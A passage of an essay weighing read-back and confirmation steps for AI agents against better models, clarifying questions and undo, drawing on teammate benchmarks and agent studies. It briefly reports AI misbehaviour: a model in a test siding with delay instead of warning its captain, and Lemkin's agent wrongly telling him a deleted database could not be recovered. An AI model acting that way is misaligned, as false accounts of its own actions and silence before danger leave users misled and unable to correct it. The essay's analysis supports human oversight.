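*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested whether an AI crew member speaks up, which is the best protection against a wrong instruction. It cites research on crew resource management and builds its cases from real accidents. In one case, a ship is heading into a storm and the third mate has a rough plot of its course. Qwen 3.7 Max gave reasons to wake the captain but never offered to do it, then sided with colleagues who wanted to wait until five in the morning,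 when the ship would be in hurricane-force winds. Claude Fable 5.1 passed a case in which a flight engineer has to keep a captain's attention on the fuel. A user can't assume that any particular agent will object when it should.

*Socratic* (Seo, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents an AI coach that watches a team at work, detects when its members understand the situation differently, and steps in. In two experiments with pairs of people, the coach significantly improved their performance with few interventions. This is the most encouraging human result among these proposals, though the coach was helping teammates who could already talk to each other. *Can we talk?* (Bogg, Birrell and colleagues) tests whether spoken conversation with a synthetic teammate improves the performance and awareness of people operating highly automated aircraft, which is a broader question than whether read-back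 catches errors.

Disaster researchers have made the strongest claims for confirmation. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) describes a system that shows an operator a short summary, the model's reasoning on request, and the exact code, and runs the code only after the operator confirms. This is good design because it combines an action preview with a stated interpretation. The paper claims that this completely removes the risk of errors introduced by the model during execution, but that would be true only if the operator found every fault in the code. Even in much smaller programs, people who knew Python fixed only 39% of silent faults.

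*τ-Elicitation* comes closest to a proper test of read-back itself. It ran the same tasks with and without a prescribed protocol, 4,800 calls in all, a comparison that the studies of radio traffic never made. It measures only the agent's half of the exchange, because the caller was a program, and it can't separate the effect of read-back from that of the spelling and confirmation steps in the same protocol.

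### Three objections

Better models may make read-back unnecessary. If the agent in the example misunderstood 0.2% of requests instead of 2%, 20 errors in 10,000 requests would get through with no read-back, compared with 87 for the weaker agent with a full preview. Improving the model would then prevent more errors than improving the check. This is a strong argument for dropping routine confirmations as models improve, and users who switch them off have already accepted it.

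The argument that better agents need less read-back is weaker for irreversible actions. Some misunderstandings begin in the request, and an agent can't work out through skill alone whether "old" means 2023 or the previous website. A better model can look for clues and guess better, but skill doesn't guarantee caution, since one capable coding model never asked about incomplete reports. Users also tend to give a better agent larger jobs, so each remaining error may do more harm.

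When an agent notices a gap in its instructions, it should ask a clarifying question. This has advantages over a read-back, because the user can answer in one sentence from what she already knows, before the agent has planned around a mistake. But the agent can ask only about gaps it notices, while a read-back also shows the guesses it made without noticing. When Yue's agent lost her instruction to wait, for example, it had no reason to ask about it. Asking early therefore doesn't replace the preview just before the action.

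The hardest objection to answer is that undoing mistaken actions can take less time than confirming every action. Suppose each confirmation takes five seconds. In the example with the exact action shown, 10,000 confirmations take about 14 hours and prevent 113 errors, or about seven minutes per error. If the owner can fix an error faster than that, she should let the agent act and correct its mistakes afterward. With the better model, preventing each error would take more than an hour of confirmations.

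That calculation includes only the errors she finds. Lemkin's agent told him recovery was impossible, although his software could restore the database. A deleted review may go unnoticed for months, until the backup containing it is gone. Some actions, such as sending an email or paying a stranger, can't be undone. Agents should ask for confirmation before those, though designers can often change an action so that it doesn't need confirmation. If the agent archives the 38,450 customers for a year instead of deleting them, the owner can skip the preview and restore any she later needs.
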